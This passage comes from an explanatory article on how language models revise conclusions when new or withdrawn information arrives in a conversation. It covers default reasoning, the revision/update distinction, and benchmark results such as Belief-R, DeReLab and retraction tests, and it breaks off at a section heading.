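# How language models revise their conclusions when text is incomplete or changes

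## Incomplete text, new information and the revision of conclusions

Belief revision means changing conclusions in response to new information. People do this often, because what they read and hear is seldom complete and sometimes wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need to do the same when a user adds a detail, changes a plan or takes back a remark partway through a conversation. They should then drop only the earlier conclusions that no longer hold.

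Suppose we are told that if a student has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. We conclude that she will study late there. If we are then told that she will study late in the library if it stays open, most people conclude only that she may or may not go, since the library might be closed. The example goes back to an experiment on human reasoning that the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989, and *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) bases a test of language models on it.

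We drop the conclusion that she is in the library even though nobody in this story has said anything false or taken anything back. We can do this only because we read the opening sentence loosely. If it were a rule without exceptions, having an essay would guarantee that she is in the library, and a locked door would prove the rule false. Ordinary speakers mean that she is normally in the library when she has an essay. That weaker rule is still true when the door is locked, and she still has an essay.

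### Default rules and defeasible reasoning

A default rule is one that we apply unless we know of an exception. Reasoning with such rules is defeasible, meaning that its conclusions are justified for now but we may have to give them up when we learn more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Defeasible Reasoning*, a defeasible argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so its conclusion can be false even if its premises are true.

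The standard example of revising a conclusion is a bird called Tweety. Birds usually fly and Tweety is a bird, so we conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we drop that conclusion but still believe that Tweety is a bird and that birds usually fly. Two default rules now conflict, because penguins usually don't fly. We follow the rule about penguins because it is more specific, since penguins are only some of the birds.

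Most of us would say that Tweety still has wings even after learning that Tweety cannot fly. We would be less sure about strong forelimb muscles, which have a causal link to flying. Some formal logics drop the conclusion about wings too, once Tweety is known to be an unusual bird. Logicians call this defect the drowning problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001). Even in this simple example, good revision means finding out which conclusions the new information affects.

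Deduction is monotonic, meaning that if a set of premises Σ entails a conclusion φ, then Σ together with any further premises Σ′ also entails φ. For example, "all penguins are birds" and "Tweety is a penguin" entail that Tweety is a bird, and no added premise can change that. One can give up a deductive conclusion only by giving up a premise. Default rules are not monotonic, and Reiter (1979) concluded in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, one of the first formal treatments, that default conclusions are best seen as beliefs that may be modified or rejected in light of later observations.

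The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a default conclusion. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe the opposite, as when we learn that Tweety is a penguin and conclude that Tweety does not fly. An undercutting defeater gives only a reason to doubt that the usual link between evidence and conclusion holds in this case. If something looks red to me and I then learn that all the light in the room is red, I lose my reason for thinking it is red, but I have no reason to think it is some other colour. The remark about the library is also an undercutting defeater, so the right answer becomes "she may or may not" rather than "she will not".

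### Learning more, and learning that something has changed

When we learn that Tweety is a penguin, we learn something that was already true. Other new information reports a change in the world. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) uses "revision" for incorporating new information about a static world and "update" for bringing a knowledge base up to date when the world changes. An instruction to raise Joe's salary by 5% is an update, because the old figure was correct until the raise.

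Mixing the two up produces absurd results, as *Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) shows with Katsuno and Mendelzon's best-known example. You look through a door into a badly lit room and see either a book or a magazine on the table, but you can't tell which. The other one is on the floor. Suppose a friend who was in the room tells you that the book is not on the table. That rules out one of the two possible arrangements, so you rightly conclude that the magazine is on the table.

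Now suppose instead that a robot goes in with orders to move the book to the floor if it is on the table. Afterwards you know, again, that the book is not on the table. If you handle this like your friend's report, you strike out the same arrangement as before and conclude that the magazine is on the table. But if the magazine was on the floor a minute ago, it would have had to jump up by itself. The sound procedure is to take each possible arrangement in turn and work out what the robot's action would have made of it. If the book was on the table, the table is now empty. If the magazine was on the table, it still is. So the magazine may or may not be there. (Aravanis also proved that Katsuno and Mendelzon's own formal rules for update do not always deliver this sensible answer, and that an added requirement to leave irrelevant matters alone blocks the absurd one.)

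The sound procedure also relies on another default rule, that things stay as they were unless something changes them. If a user mentions in March that she lives in Seattle, an assistant may reasonably assume so in June. One way to separate discoveries from changes is to attach a time to every statement, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) credits to Katsuno and Mendelzon, but people in conversation rarely supply the times. Boutilier's *Generalized Update* (1995) argues that routine belief change involves both discoveries and changes. For example, a June message about a new flat in Portland reports a move and also reveals that the assistant may have been wrong for weeks. Work on language models seldom distinguishes "revision" from "update", and uses "revision" for any change of conclusion because of new text.

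### The forms new text can take

New text can take several forms, which a reader should handle differently. The examples in this table all follow the statement "She has an essay to finish".

| Form | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Added premise | "If the library stays open, she will study late there." | Adds a consideration and contradicts nothing |
| Correction | "No, it's her flatmate who has the essay." | Replaces an earlier statement with a different one |
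| Withdrawal | "Ignore what I said about the essay." | Cancels an earlier statement without asserting its opposite |
| Implied change | "Her term is over and she's on the train home." | Makes an earlier fact outdated without mentioning it |
| Irrelevant remark | "Her sister plays the cello." | Has no bearing on the conclusion |

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) defines withdrawal as removing a statement from the premises without adding its negation. This is easy to confuse with denial, but after someone withdraws "she has an essay", she may still have one. A conclusion can also remain valid after a premise is withdrawn if it has other support. In one of the paper's test items, the model must choose a candidate who has priority or, if there is none, the one with the highest score. A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, so the answer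 is B. When the user then withdraws B's priority, the answer is still B because B has the highest score.

When a change is only implied, the hard part is noticing it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collects 400 such cases. In some, the old and new messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in Portland. In others, the model has to infer that a change in one fact affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day says months later that he broke a leg playing basketball, then asks for help planning his commute without ever saying that he stopped cycling. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best one answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

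Without irrelevant remarks, a test cannot detect a model that wavers after any new remark. A scholar who learns that her car is not in front of the house has no reason to doubt that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Such remarks look trivial beside relevant ones, but a reader has to recognise that they are irrelevant before ignoring them.

### Update cases and keep cases

Whether someone should give up a conclusion depends on their reasons for holding it, and two people can hold the same beliefs for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Both then learn that the party will oppose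 the subsidy. Abe should still expect Smith to vote for it, but Bob should now expect her to vote against it.

Test designers therefore need both update cases, in which the new text changes the right answer, and keep cases, in which it doesn't. ("Update" is broader here than in Katsuno and Mendelzon, since the new text may report either a discovery or a change.) Replacing the added premise in the library example with "if she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library" makes it a keep case. The original conclusion stands, because textbooks are merely another reason to go. If *p* is the essay, *r* the added condition and *q* studying late, the open library turns the rule into "*p* and *r* together lead to *q*", while the textbooks turn it into "*p* or *r* leads to *q*". The two added sentences have the same grammatical form, so telling them apart requires knowledge of libraries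 and textbooks.

A model can handle either kind of case well or badly:

| | Model changes its answer | Model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Update case** | Right, if the new answer is the correct one | Inertia: it keeps a conclusion the text no longer supports |
| **Keep case** | Over-revision: it drops a conclusion the text still supports | Right |

The condition in the first cell matters in practice because a model can change its answer in response to the news about the library and still be wrong, as when it goes from "she will study there" to "she will not."

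A model that flips its answer whenever the user says anything further gets a perfect score on a test of yes-or-no questions with only update cases, and a model that always repeats itself gets one on a test with only keep cases. Neither score measures judgement. Mixing the cases helps only if the tester reports them separately, because an average can also hide a habit. The test by Wilie and colleagues has 1,744 items with an added premise, 1,074 of them update cases and 670 keep cases. The right answer to every update case is that the matter is open, so a model that always gave this answer would score about 62%. Wilie and colleagues compared the two kinds for about 30 models available by 2024, and found that models that did better on update cases typically did worse on keep cases. That is roughly what one would expect if the models differed more in their readiness to change an answer than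 in their skill at telling when to change it.

### What a model does with new text

A model's context is all the text it has when it answers, including its own earlier replies. In an ordinary chat, the software adds each new message to the end of the conversation, and the model computes its next reply from the whole conversation. A message that withdraws "B has priority" does not remove the original statement from the context.

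Park and colleagues contrast this with a program that reasons by formal logic, which deletes the withdrawn premise and derives its conclusions afresh from the remaining premises alone. A language model has to match the withdrawal to the right statement, disregard that statement although it is still in the text, and reconsider what is left, and its design does not guarantee that it will do any of this. The old material can also influence the reply in two ways, because current language models store a set of numbers for each earlier piece of text and use them to produce every new word. The model can draw on the numbers for "B has priority". It can also draw on the numbers for its earlier answer, which may already be affected by the withdrawn statement because the model computed them after reading the evidence.

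*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a flat map, and three turns later asked for a different method, t-SNE, instead. The model wrote the t-SNE code but carried over a distance setting from its UMAP answer, which introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply from the context, the new code was correct. They then had another model look for such carry-over in 150 real conversations, with replies generated by GPT-5.2. It flagged 104 of 729 turns (14.3%).

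Huang and colleagues tested whether context length alone caused the problem. They took the 96 flagged turns in the three most common categories, replaced the model's earlier replies with random encyclopedia passages of the same length, and ran the turns again. None was flagged. Some drop was inevitable, because a fallible judge will not repeat all its flags on a second run and the passages contain little that a model could plausibly carry over. Still, a fall from 96 to zero is hard to reconcile with the idea that length alone is the cause.

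Researchers use the term context pollution when a model's own earlier replies make its later answers less accurate. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses this as p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U), where U stands for the user's messages and A for the model's earlier replies. The inequality means that a model is on average less likely to be right when it can see its own replies. It applies to tasks that a user specifies bit by bit, where an early misreading stays in the context and keeps influencing later answers. In the real conversations that Huang and colleagues studied, however, removing every earlier reply made answers modestly worse, presumably because users often refer back to them. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) gives the example of a novelist who changes a character's motives, only for the old ones to reappear later because the model cannot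 tell which parts of the transcript to disregard. Models keep the whole transcript in context by default, but some products, including the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, now summarise or clear parts of it.

The context is separate from what a model learned in training. Training sets the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it turns text into a reply, and these hold general knowledge, such as the fact that penguins can't fly. Ordinary conversation doesn't change the weights, so a user who corrects a model changes only the text it answers from. Developers can also edit the weights to change a particular fact, but Wilie and colleagues set this aside because developers do it from outside the model. A model uses both its context and its training. For example, the fact that one can't study in a closed library isn't in the student's story, so the model has to supply it from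 training.

Researchers in this area use "belief" to mean what a model's answers state or imply is true, given the text so far. They are not claiming that the model has inner convictions.

Researchers have documented both inertia and over-revision, and they disagree about which error is the main one. One view is that models mostly hold on to conclusions that later text has made obsolete. Another is that they give up sound conclusions too easily, treating a challenge or a withdrawn reason as grounds for a new answer. A third is that models keep no reliable record of what the text supports, so they may cling to one conclusion and drop another without good reason for either. These views are differences of emphasis rather than organised camps, and the same paper often lends support to two of them.

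## The view that models hold on to outdated conclusions

Most of the evidence that models hold on to outdated conclusions comes from two tests. Belief-R, from 2024, extends the library example to hundreds of short stories and measures whether a model notices that an added premise weakens a conclusion. DeReLab, from 2026, gives models facts one at a time in a conversation, and some of these facts overturn the answer the model has just given.

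### Belief-R

Wilie and colleagues started with ATOMIC, a public collection of everyday if-then knowledge. A typical entry is that if X compliments Y, Y will probably return the compliment. GPT-4 series models turned the entries into pairs of opening premises, for example that Jessica frowns if John whispers to distract his opponents, and that John does whisper. The same models then wrote the third premises. Some of these add a requirement closely tied to the first condition, as the open library does. Others give an unrelated condition that leads to the same result, such as that Jessica frowns if John spills coffee on the table.

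The right answers came from human annotators rather than GPT-4. Five annotators answered each question, and the researchers kept only the questions on which at least four agreed, about 65% of the original set. This left 537 stories with an added requirement and 335 with another route. Each story appears twice, once forwards ("she has an essay, so she will study late") and once backwards ("she will not study late, so she has no essay"), which gives the 1,074 update cases and 670 keep cases. The annotators saw only the forward versions, and the researchers carried the answers over to the backward ones.

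A model can't revise a conclusion it never reached, so Wilie and colleagues first asked the models about the two opening premises alone. They analysed only the models that got at least 75% of these easy questions right. Most of the smaller models that passed got almost none of the update cases right. Eight larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, did only slightly better.

The researchers scored each model by averaging its accuracy on update cases and its accuracy on keep cases. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 51.7%. The table compares some of the larger models, all answering without instructions to reason first, with two strategies that require no reading.

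| | Update cases right | Keep cases right | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the original conclusion | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always answer "may or may not" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8% | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3 70B | 11.0% | 92.1% | 51.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.7% | 82.7% | 51.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35.4% | 36.6% | 36.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo beat a program that ignores the third premise by less than two percentage points. Any model that switches to "may or may not" at a fixed rate *r*, whatever the third premise is, scores 50%. It gets a share *r* of the update cases right and a share 1 − *r* of the keep cases, and its score is the mean of the two. Raising *r* improves accuracy on the update cases and lowers it on the keep cases by the same amount, which would produce the trade-off that Wilie and colleagues observed.

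GPT-4 Turbo was only slightly more likely to change its answer when it should have than when it shouldn't have. It switched to the right new answer in 16.8% of the cases that called for a change, and it abandoned the right answer in 13.3% of the cases that didn't.

The combined score is therefore no evidence of inertia, because a model that gave up every conclusion would also get 50%. The evidence is in the separate accuracies: six of the eight larger models got between 9% and 20% of update cases right and between 76% and 92% of keep cases, which shows a strong tendency to keep the original conclusion. But these models were also poor at telling the two kinds of case apart, so making them readier to change their answers would mostly have reduced errors on update cases while adding errors on keep cases.

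The lean varied within the test. On the backward stories, which are harder because they involve negation, accuracy was notably higher on update cases and much lower on keep cases. Mixtral did little better on either kind of case than random guessing among the three answers. Asking the models to plan or to reason step by step raised the combined score by only about one point on average.

Two features of Belief-R limit its usefulness for measuring inertia. A reader who takes every "if" as a rule without exceptions will also keep the original conclusion, so some of the apparent inertia may be strict logic. The final question also lists all three premises together, so a model only has to recognize that the third premise matters, not take back anything it has said. Holding on to a stated conclusion is a different failure, which researchers can observe only in a conversation.

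### DeReLab

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated 900 such conversations by computer. Each opens with general rules and a question, then adds one fact at a time and repeats the question after each. The things described have invented names, such as Zibber and Kitylu, so a model can't answer from memory as it could with penguins.

Each conversation is based on a graph whose points stand for things and properties and whose links stand for rules and exceptions. After each new fact, a program finds the right answer by tracing the links from the thing to the property in question. Specific information overrides general information, and a fact about the thing itself overrides anything it inherits from its category. If two conflicting lines of support are equally specific, the right answer is "unknown". Because the program supplies the answers, the researchers can make conversations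 as long and complex as they like without paying anyone to label them.

In 300 of the conversations the model has to follow a chain of default rules. The other 600 concern hierarchies of categories, and the model has to work out whether a particular member inherits a property.

In a hypothetical default-rule conversation that follows the test's sentence patterns, the model is told that tools are generally made of titanium, that titanium objects are generally stored outdoors, and that the Zibber is a tool. Asked whether the Zibber is stored outdoors, the model correctly answers yes. The next message confirms that the Zibber is made of titanium, which supports the conclusion, and the model correctly answers yes again. Another message then adds that the Zibber is an exception to the rule about titanium objects. The right answer is now no, but the model still answers yes.

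Sadhu and colleagues measure this with a bias gap:

bias gap = accuracy on supporting facts − accuracy on defeating facts

They count only facts that arrive right after the model has answered yes, because they want to know whether it will give up that answer. In the Zibber conversation the model was right on the one supporting fact and wrong on the one defeating fact, so the gap is 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always says yes would have a gap of about 1 overall, and a model that is equally accurate on both kinds of fact has a gap of 0, even if it does badly on both.

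The table gives results for five of the nine models tested. It also includes a second run of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. The first three columns of figures come from the default-rule conversations.

| Model | Right on supporting facts | Right on defeating facts | Bias gap | Right on defeating facts, category conversations |
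|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.94 | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.67 | 62.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.67 | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.55 | 53.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.09 | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.01 | 90.8% |

GPT-5.1's results on the default rules are close to those of a program that always prints "yes". Sadhu and colleagues call the bias near-universal because 17 of the 19 combinations of model and reasoning type they could test showed a statistically significant gap. But the size of the gap varies widely. Google's Gemma-4-31B, answering without extended thinking, revised its conclusion correctly after nine in ten defeating facts.

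In the category conversations, by contrast, GPT-5.1 got 71.2% of defeating facts right and GPT-5-mini got nearly all of them. Sadhu and colleagues think default rules are harder because their conversations also contain disputes between sources of different reliability, distracting facts and strings of exceptions.

The instructions to the models may also have contributed. In the category conversations, the prompt told models to answer "no" if something explicitly blocks the inheritance and "unknown" if they can't tell. In the default-rule conversations, it offered the same three answers without explaining when to use "no" or "unknown". Learning that the Zibber is an exception to the rule about titanium removes a reason to think it is outdoors, but doesn't show that it is indoors. "Unknown" is therefore a natural reply, much like "she may or may not" in the library example, but DeReLab counts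 it as an error, as it does "yes".

Another of their measures suggests that when GPT-5-mini was wrong, it often answered "unknown". Sadhu and colleagues looked at stretches of conversation in which the right answer changed, and counted how often a model wrongly ended on the answer it had started with. On default rules, Qwen3-32B did this in 48.3% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 43.3%, but GPT-5-mini in only 2.0%. If GPT-5-mini had kept saying "yes" after four out of five defeating facts, it should have ended on its starting answer much more often. Either later facts changed its answer, or many of its errors were "unknown" rather than "yes". The evidence of inertia is therefore strong for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B but doubtful for GPT-5-mini.

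### Whether models see that a fact weakens their conclusion

A model may show inertia because it fails to recognize that a new fact counts against its conclusion, or because it recognizes this and keeps the conclusion anyway. To distinguish these causes, Sadhu and colleagues also asked, after each fact in the default-rule conversations, whether the fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

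GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right answer to the main question after only 20.3% of them. So for at least three-quarters of the defeating facts, it labelled the fact correctly and still answered the question wrongly. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 85.1% correctly and answered correctly after 14.9%. Sadhu and colleagues call this pattern "know-but-don't-output". If they are right, these models process the new text correctly and fail only at the last step, when they should change their answer.

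The models always answered the main question first, so their labels may reflect conclusions they reached only after answering. To check this, the researchers reversed the order of the two questions for six open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights).

When the question about the fact's effect came first, recognition fell sharply. Gemma-4-31B labelled 26.4% of defeating facts correctly, down from 97.0%, and Qwen3-32B 41.4%, down from 80.3%. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that much of the original labelling was based on the answer already given, since a model that has just answered "no" can easily label the new fact as weakening. This explanation fits Gemma-4-31B, which had usually answered the main question correctly. It fits Qwen3-32B less well, because that model had labelled 80.3% of the facts correctly after answering the main question correctly only 30.7% of the time.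 Perhaps answering the main question helped it process the fact even when its answer was wrong.

When the order of the questions was reversed, the bias gap stayed about the same for Gemma-4-31B (0.09 and 0.08) and grew for the other five models. Qwen3-32B's gap rose from 0.67 to 0.82. On default rules, Gemma-4-26B-A4B had no gap in the original order but a gap of 0.26 in the new one. So the order of the questions doesn't explain inertia, though it affects how much of it a test finds. The idea that models know more than their answers show has much weaker support. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with GPT-5.1 or GPT-5-mini, so the most striking example of the pattern hasn't been checked this way.

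### The effect of extended thinking

Sadhu and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with and without extended thinking. On default rules, extended thinking cut the bias gap from 0.67 to 0.01. Accuracy on defeating facts rose from 30.7% to 87.3%, while accuracy on supporting facts fell from 97.6% to 88.1%.

Despite that fall, extended thinking made the model better at telling which facts mattered. If it had only made the model readier to change its answer, as with the trade-off in Belief-R, the mean of the two accuracies would have stayed about the same, but it rose from 64% to 88%. The model also improved on the harder category conversations, where some facts concern a different branch of the hierarchy and should change nothing. Its accuracy after such facts rose from 68.3% to 93.9%.

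This result also affects how we should read the other rows of the table. The prompt told every model to output only the answer word, so a model without extended thinking had to reply without first tracing the chain of rules. GPT-5.1 was in this position, because the researchers list only GPT-5-mini and the thinking version of Qwen3-32B as reasoning before they answered. Its 3.5% result, which comes from answering immediately, is weak evidence about what it would do if it could reason first, and weaker still about the newer models of late 2026.

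But extended thinking may not always prevent inertia. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, and its gap on default rules was as large as that of Qwen3-32B without extended thinking. If many of GPT-5-mini's wrong answers were "unknown", it is a weaker counterexample. Still, only one model showed a clear benefit, and the researchers did not test its thinking version with the questions in reverse order.

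Earlier attempts to make models reason were disappointing. Wilie and colleagues gained about a point by prompting models to think step by step. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that this kind of prompt often lowered accuracy. Among the models that scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by 11 points on average. In the faulty reasoning, models treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", or required strict deduction where the question called for a default conclusion. Most of these models dated from 2024 or earlier, before developers commonly trained models to reason at length, which may explain why extended thinking helped Qwen3-32B so much more.

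### Confirmation bias

Sadhu and colleagues describe the bias gap as a form of confirmation bias. Psychologists use this term for the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. Researchers who study language models have used it for several things, not all of them forms of inertia.

In DeReLab, the researchers decide which facts the model receives, and the bias lies in how the model responds to them. A model can also be biased in which facts it looks for. The psychologist Peter Wason published the classic experiment on this bias in people in 1960. He told 29 participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. He told them whether each one fitted.

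Suppose a participant guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and tries 8-10-12, then 20-22-24. The answer is yes both times, so the participant has no reason to drop the guess. But the rule was any three increasing numbers, and only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1-2-3, would reveal the mistake. Six of the 29 participants got the rule right at their first announcement. These six had proposed an average of 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

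Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a similar game to eleven models, with many different rules and up to 45 rounds. Every model proposed more triples that fitted its guess than triples that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. Prompts borrowed from research on people, which for instance tell the model to vary one property of its last triple to the opposite, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. (Proposing triples that fit one's guess isn't always a mistake. If the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, a fitting triple can get a "no" and refute the guess. The rules in this experiment were mostly broad.)

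Qwen3-32B also played this game, and extended thinking had a different effect from the one in DeReLab. With it, the model found the rule in 41% of games instead of 33%, but its ratio of contradicting to fitting triples fell from 0.50 to 0.14. So extended thinking made the model much better at responding to contrary evidence supplied by someone else, but no more inclined to look for it. This matters for recognising inertia because a model that only runs tests its guess is likely to pass will rarely meet a reason to revise, and may keep a wrong conclusion for a long time without ignoring any evidence.

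*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses a third definition, in which confirmation bias is a model's tendency to amplify the framing or assumptions of the user's prompt, even when these are wrong. Under this definition, a model that drops a correct answer because the user assumes something else shows confirmation bias, although its error is over-revision. The same label therefore covers models that won't change their answers and models that change them too easily. Before we count a report of confirmation bias as evidence of inertia, we have to check what the researcher measured.

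### Tests that show less inertia

Other tests of defeasible reasoning suggest that inertia depends a good deal on the model and the question. The largest, DEFREASING, has about 95,000 questions on whether a kind of animal inherits a property (Allaway and McKeown, 2025, *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*). In a typical question, the model reads that cats sleep in trees and that a Wumox, an invented animal, is a cat, so Wumoxes sleep in trees. It then reads either that leopards are cats and sleep in trees, or that cheetahs are cats and don't. The model has to say whether the new information makes the conclusion more likely, less likely or neither.

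Most of the 12 models tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, did better on strengthening evidence than on weakening evidence, as the view that models hold on to conclusions would predict. Four did the reverse, including the two strongest, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 recognised strengthening evidence such as the leopards only 1% of the time and weakening evidence such as the cheetahs 77.5% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 0.8% and 98.6% of the time. Both models answered "no impact" to about 60% of all the questions, including nearly all of those with leopards.

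This tendency not to count supporting evidence as support produces the opposite of a bias gap. No model did consistently well, and the best overall score was about 0.64 out of 1 on F1, a measure that falls if a model neglects any of the three answers. But DEFREASING tests only how well models judge the effect of a new fact on a conclusion, which GPT-5-mini did very well in DeReLab. Since it never requires a model to withdraw a conclusion, it can show whether models recognise that new text is relevant but not whether they revise their conclusions in response.

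Kirkpatrick and Sterken came closer to testing whether models withdraw conclusions. They gave 28 models all the premises at once, for example that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety doesn't fly, and asked whether one can reasonably infer that Tweety flies. The models answered such questions correctly 87% of the time on average. The best, Claude 3 Opus, scored 96.5% across 15 uncontroversial patterns of default reasoning.

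Even models from 2024 usually respected an exception when they saw it from the start. This suggests that the inertia in DeReLab has to do with the exception arriving after the model has answered. But the tests also differ in other ways, such as how directly the exceptions bear on the conclusion. Kirkpatrick and Sterken's exceptions directly contradict it, whereas a model in DeReLab may have to trace a defeating fact through a chain of up to 20 properties. Testing the effect of timing alone would require giving the same models the same facts both all at once and one at a time.

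Some models even reject a default rule because of an exception, which doesn't justify doing so. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) asked seven open-weight models whether statements such as "Birds fly" were true, mentioned an exception, and asked again. Every model became significantly less likely to accept the rule. On a set of abstract rules such as "Birds have property P", four of the seven stopped accepting any rule after reading an exception to it. One of the four, Mixtral, accepted fewer than 10% of the abstract rules even after reading an example that supported the rule.

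## The view that models give up sound conclusions too easily

Birds usually fly even though penguins can't, so a model that rejects "birds fly" after learning about penguins has given up too much. Those who see this as the main error argue that models treat almost any doubt as a reason to change their answer. The clearest evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who withdraw one reason for a conclusion and check whether the model keeps the conclusion when another reason still supports it.

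### Withdrawing one of two reasons

Their main task is the choice among three candidates described earlier. B wins by priority, and after the user withdraws that priority, B still wins because it has the highest score. In the matching update case, A has the highest score, so the withdrawal changes the answer from B to A. The withdrawal message is worded the same in both cases, so a model can tell them apart only by going back to the scores.

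Park and colleagues gave the task to ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered, read the withdrawal and answered again, with the whole exchange still in its context. Before the withdrawal, the models were essentially always right. Afterwards, they got 93.1% of the update cases right, but only 46.7% of the keep cases.

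The researchers also adapted three older tests. FOLIO consists of short logical arguments whose conclusion is true, false or unknown given the premises. In ProofWriter, the model makes the same judgment from a small set of facts and rules, and the user withdraws three of them at once. In bAbI, the model must say where a person is after a series of reported movements. The table shows average accuracy when the models had to answer immediately and when they could first write a brief reason.

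| Task | Before the withdrawal | Keep cases | Update cases | Keep cases, brief reason first | Update cases, brief reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |

FOLIO and ProofWriter show the same tendency as the candidate task, but they are weaker evidence. The models got many of these questions wrong before anything was withdrawn, so some of the errors on cases where the conclusion should be kept are ordinary mistakes in logic. The FOLIO figures also rest on only 24 original arguments, which the researchers turned into 500 test cases by renaming things, shuffling premises and negating conclusions.

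### Whether a habit of changing explains the errors

If a model always dropped a candidate whose priority the user withdrew and picked the better of the other two, it would get every update case right and every keep case wrong. Three of the ten models come close to this. OLMo-3-7B got 98.9% of update cases and 0.2% of keep cases right, and OLMo-2-7B and Mistral-7B had similar results.

These models were still reading the scores, since a model that jumped to one of the other two candidates at random would get only half of the update cases right. Their mistake seems to be about what the user took back. In one keep case S scored 837, X scored 774 and U scored 701, and the user withdrew S's priority. Gemma-3-27B wrote that it should now choose the highest score, and then that "X has the highest score at 774". It had treated the withdrawal of S's priority as the withdrawal of S. (Park and colleagues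 picked this example because many models failed on it, so it illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is.)

The habit doesn't explain the results of all ten models. As with Belief-R, a model that changes its answer at a fixed rate, whatever the scores are, averages at most 50% over the two kinds of case. OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-7B averaged between 44% and 50%, but Qwen3-32B averaged 98.9% and Llama-3.1-8B 94.0%. The headline figure of 46.7% averages models whose accuracy on keep cases ran from 0.2% to 97.8%. Size doesn't explain the difference either, because Llama-3.1-8B got 91.1% of the keep cases right and the larger Qwen3-14B got 17.1%.

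On the two logic tests, the right answer to every update case is "unknown", so a model with the habit of saying "unknown" after any withdrawal would get them all right. The FOLIO results look a good deal like the product of that habit. The models were right more often on update cases (81.3%) than on the original questions (63.1%), which would be odd if they were carefully working out what followed from what was left. Llama-3.1-8B, which did so well with the candidates, got 90.6% of FOLIO's update cases right and 16.4% of its keep cases. Some models may have leaned towards "unknown" from the start, but the withdrawal made matters worse, since average accuracy on keep cases fell by 32 points after it.

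ProofWriter fits the habit less well, since the models got fewer than half of its update cases right. One item says that the bald eagle is big, that it is blue, and that if it is big then it is blue. When the user withdraws "the bald eagle is blue", the other two statements still prove it. All five models whose reasons Park and colleagues printed got this wrong, even with a brief reason first. Some answered "false", as if losing the evidence for a statement were evidence against it. (This item, too, was among the hardest.)

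The accuracy figures for bAbI don't show whether models more often gave up too much or too little. If the reports are that Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden, withdrawing the first report leaves her in the garden, and withdrawing the second puts her back in the kitchen. Models did slightly worse on the second kind of case. This could be inertia, where a model keeps answering "garden". But the models could also answer "unknown", which was never right in this test. A model that answers "unknown" after the garden report is withdrawn has given up too much, because the kitchen report still stands. The figures count both answers simply as wrong.

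The keep cases in bAbI are also easier in one respect. The user withdraws an older report or a report about somebody else, never the report that supports the answer. In the candidate task, the user always withdraws the reason the model has just used.

### The effect of reasoning first

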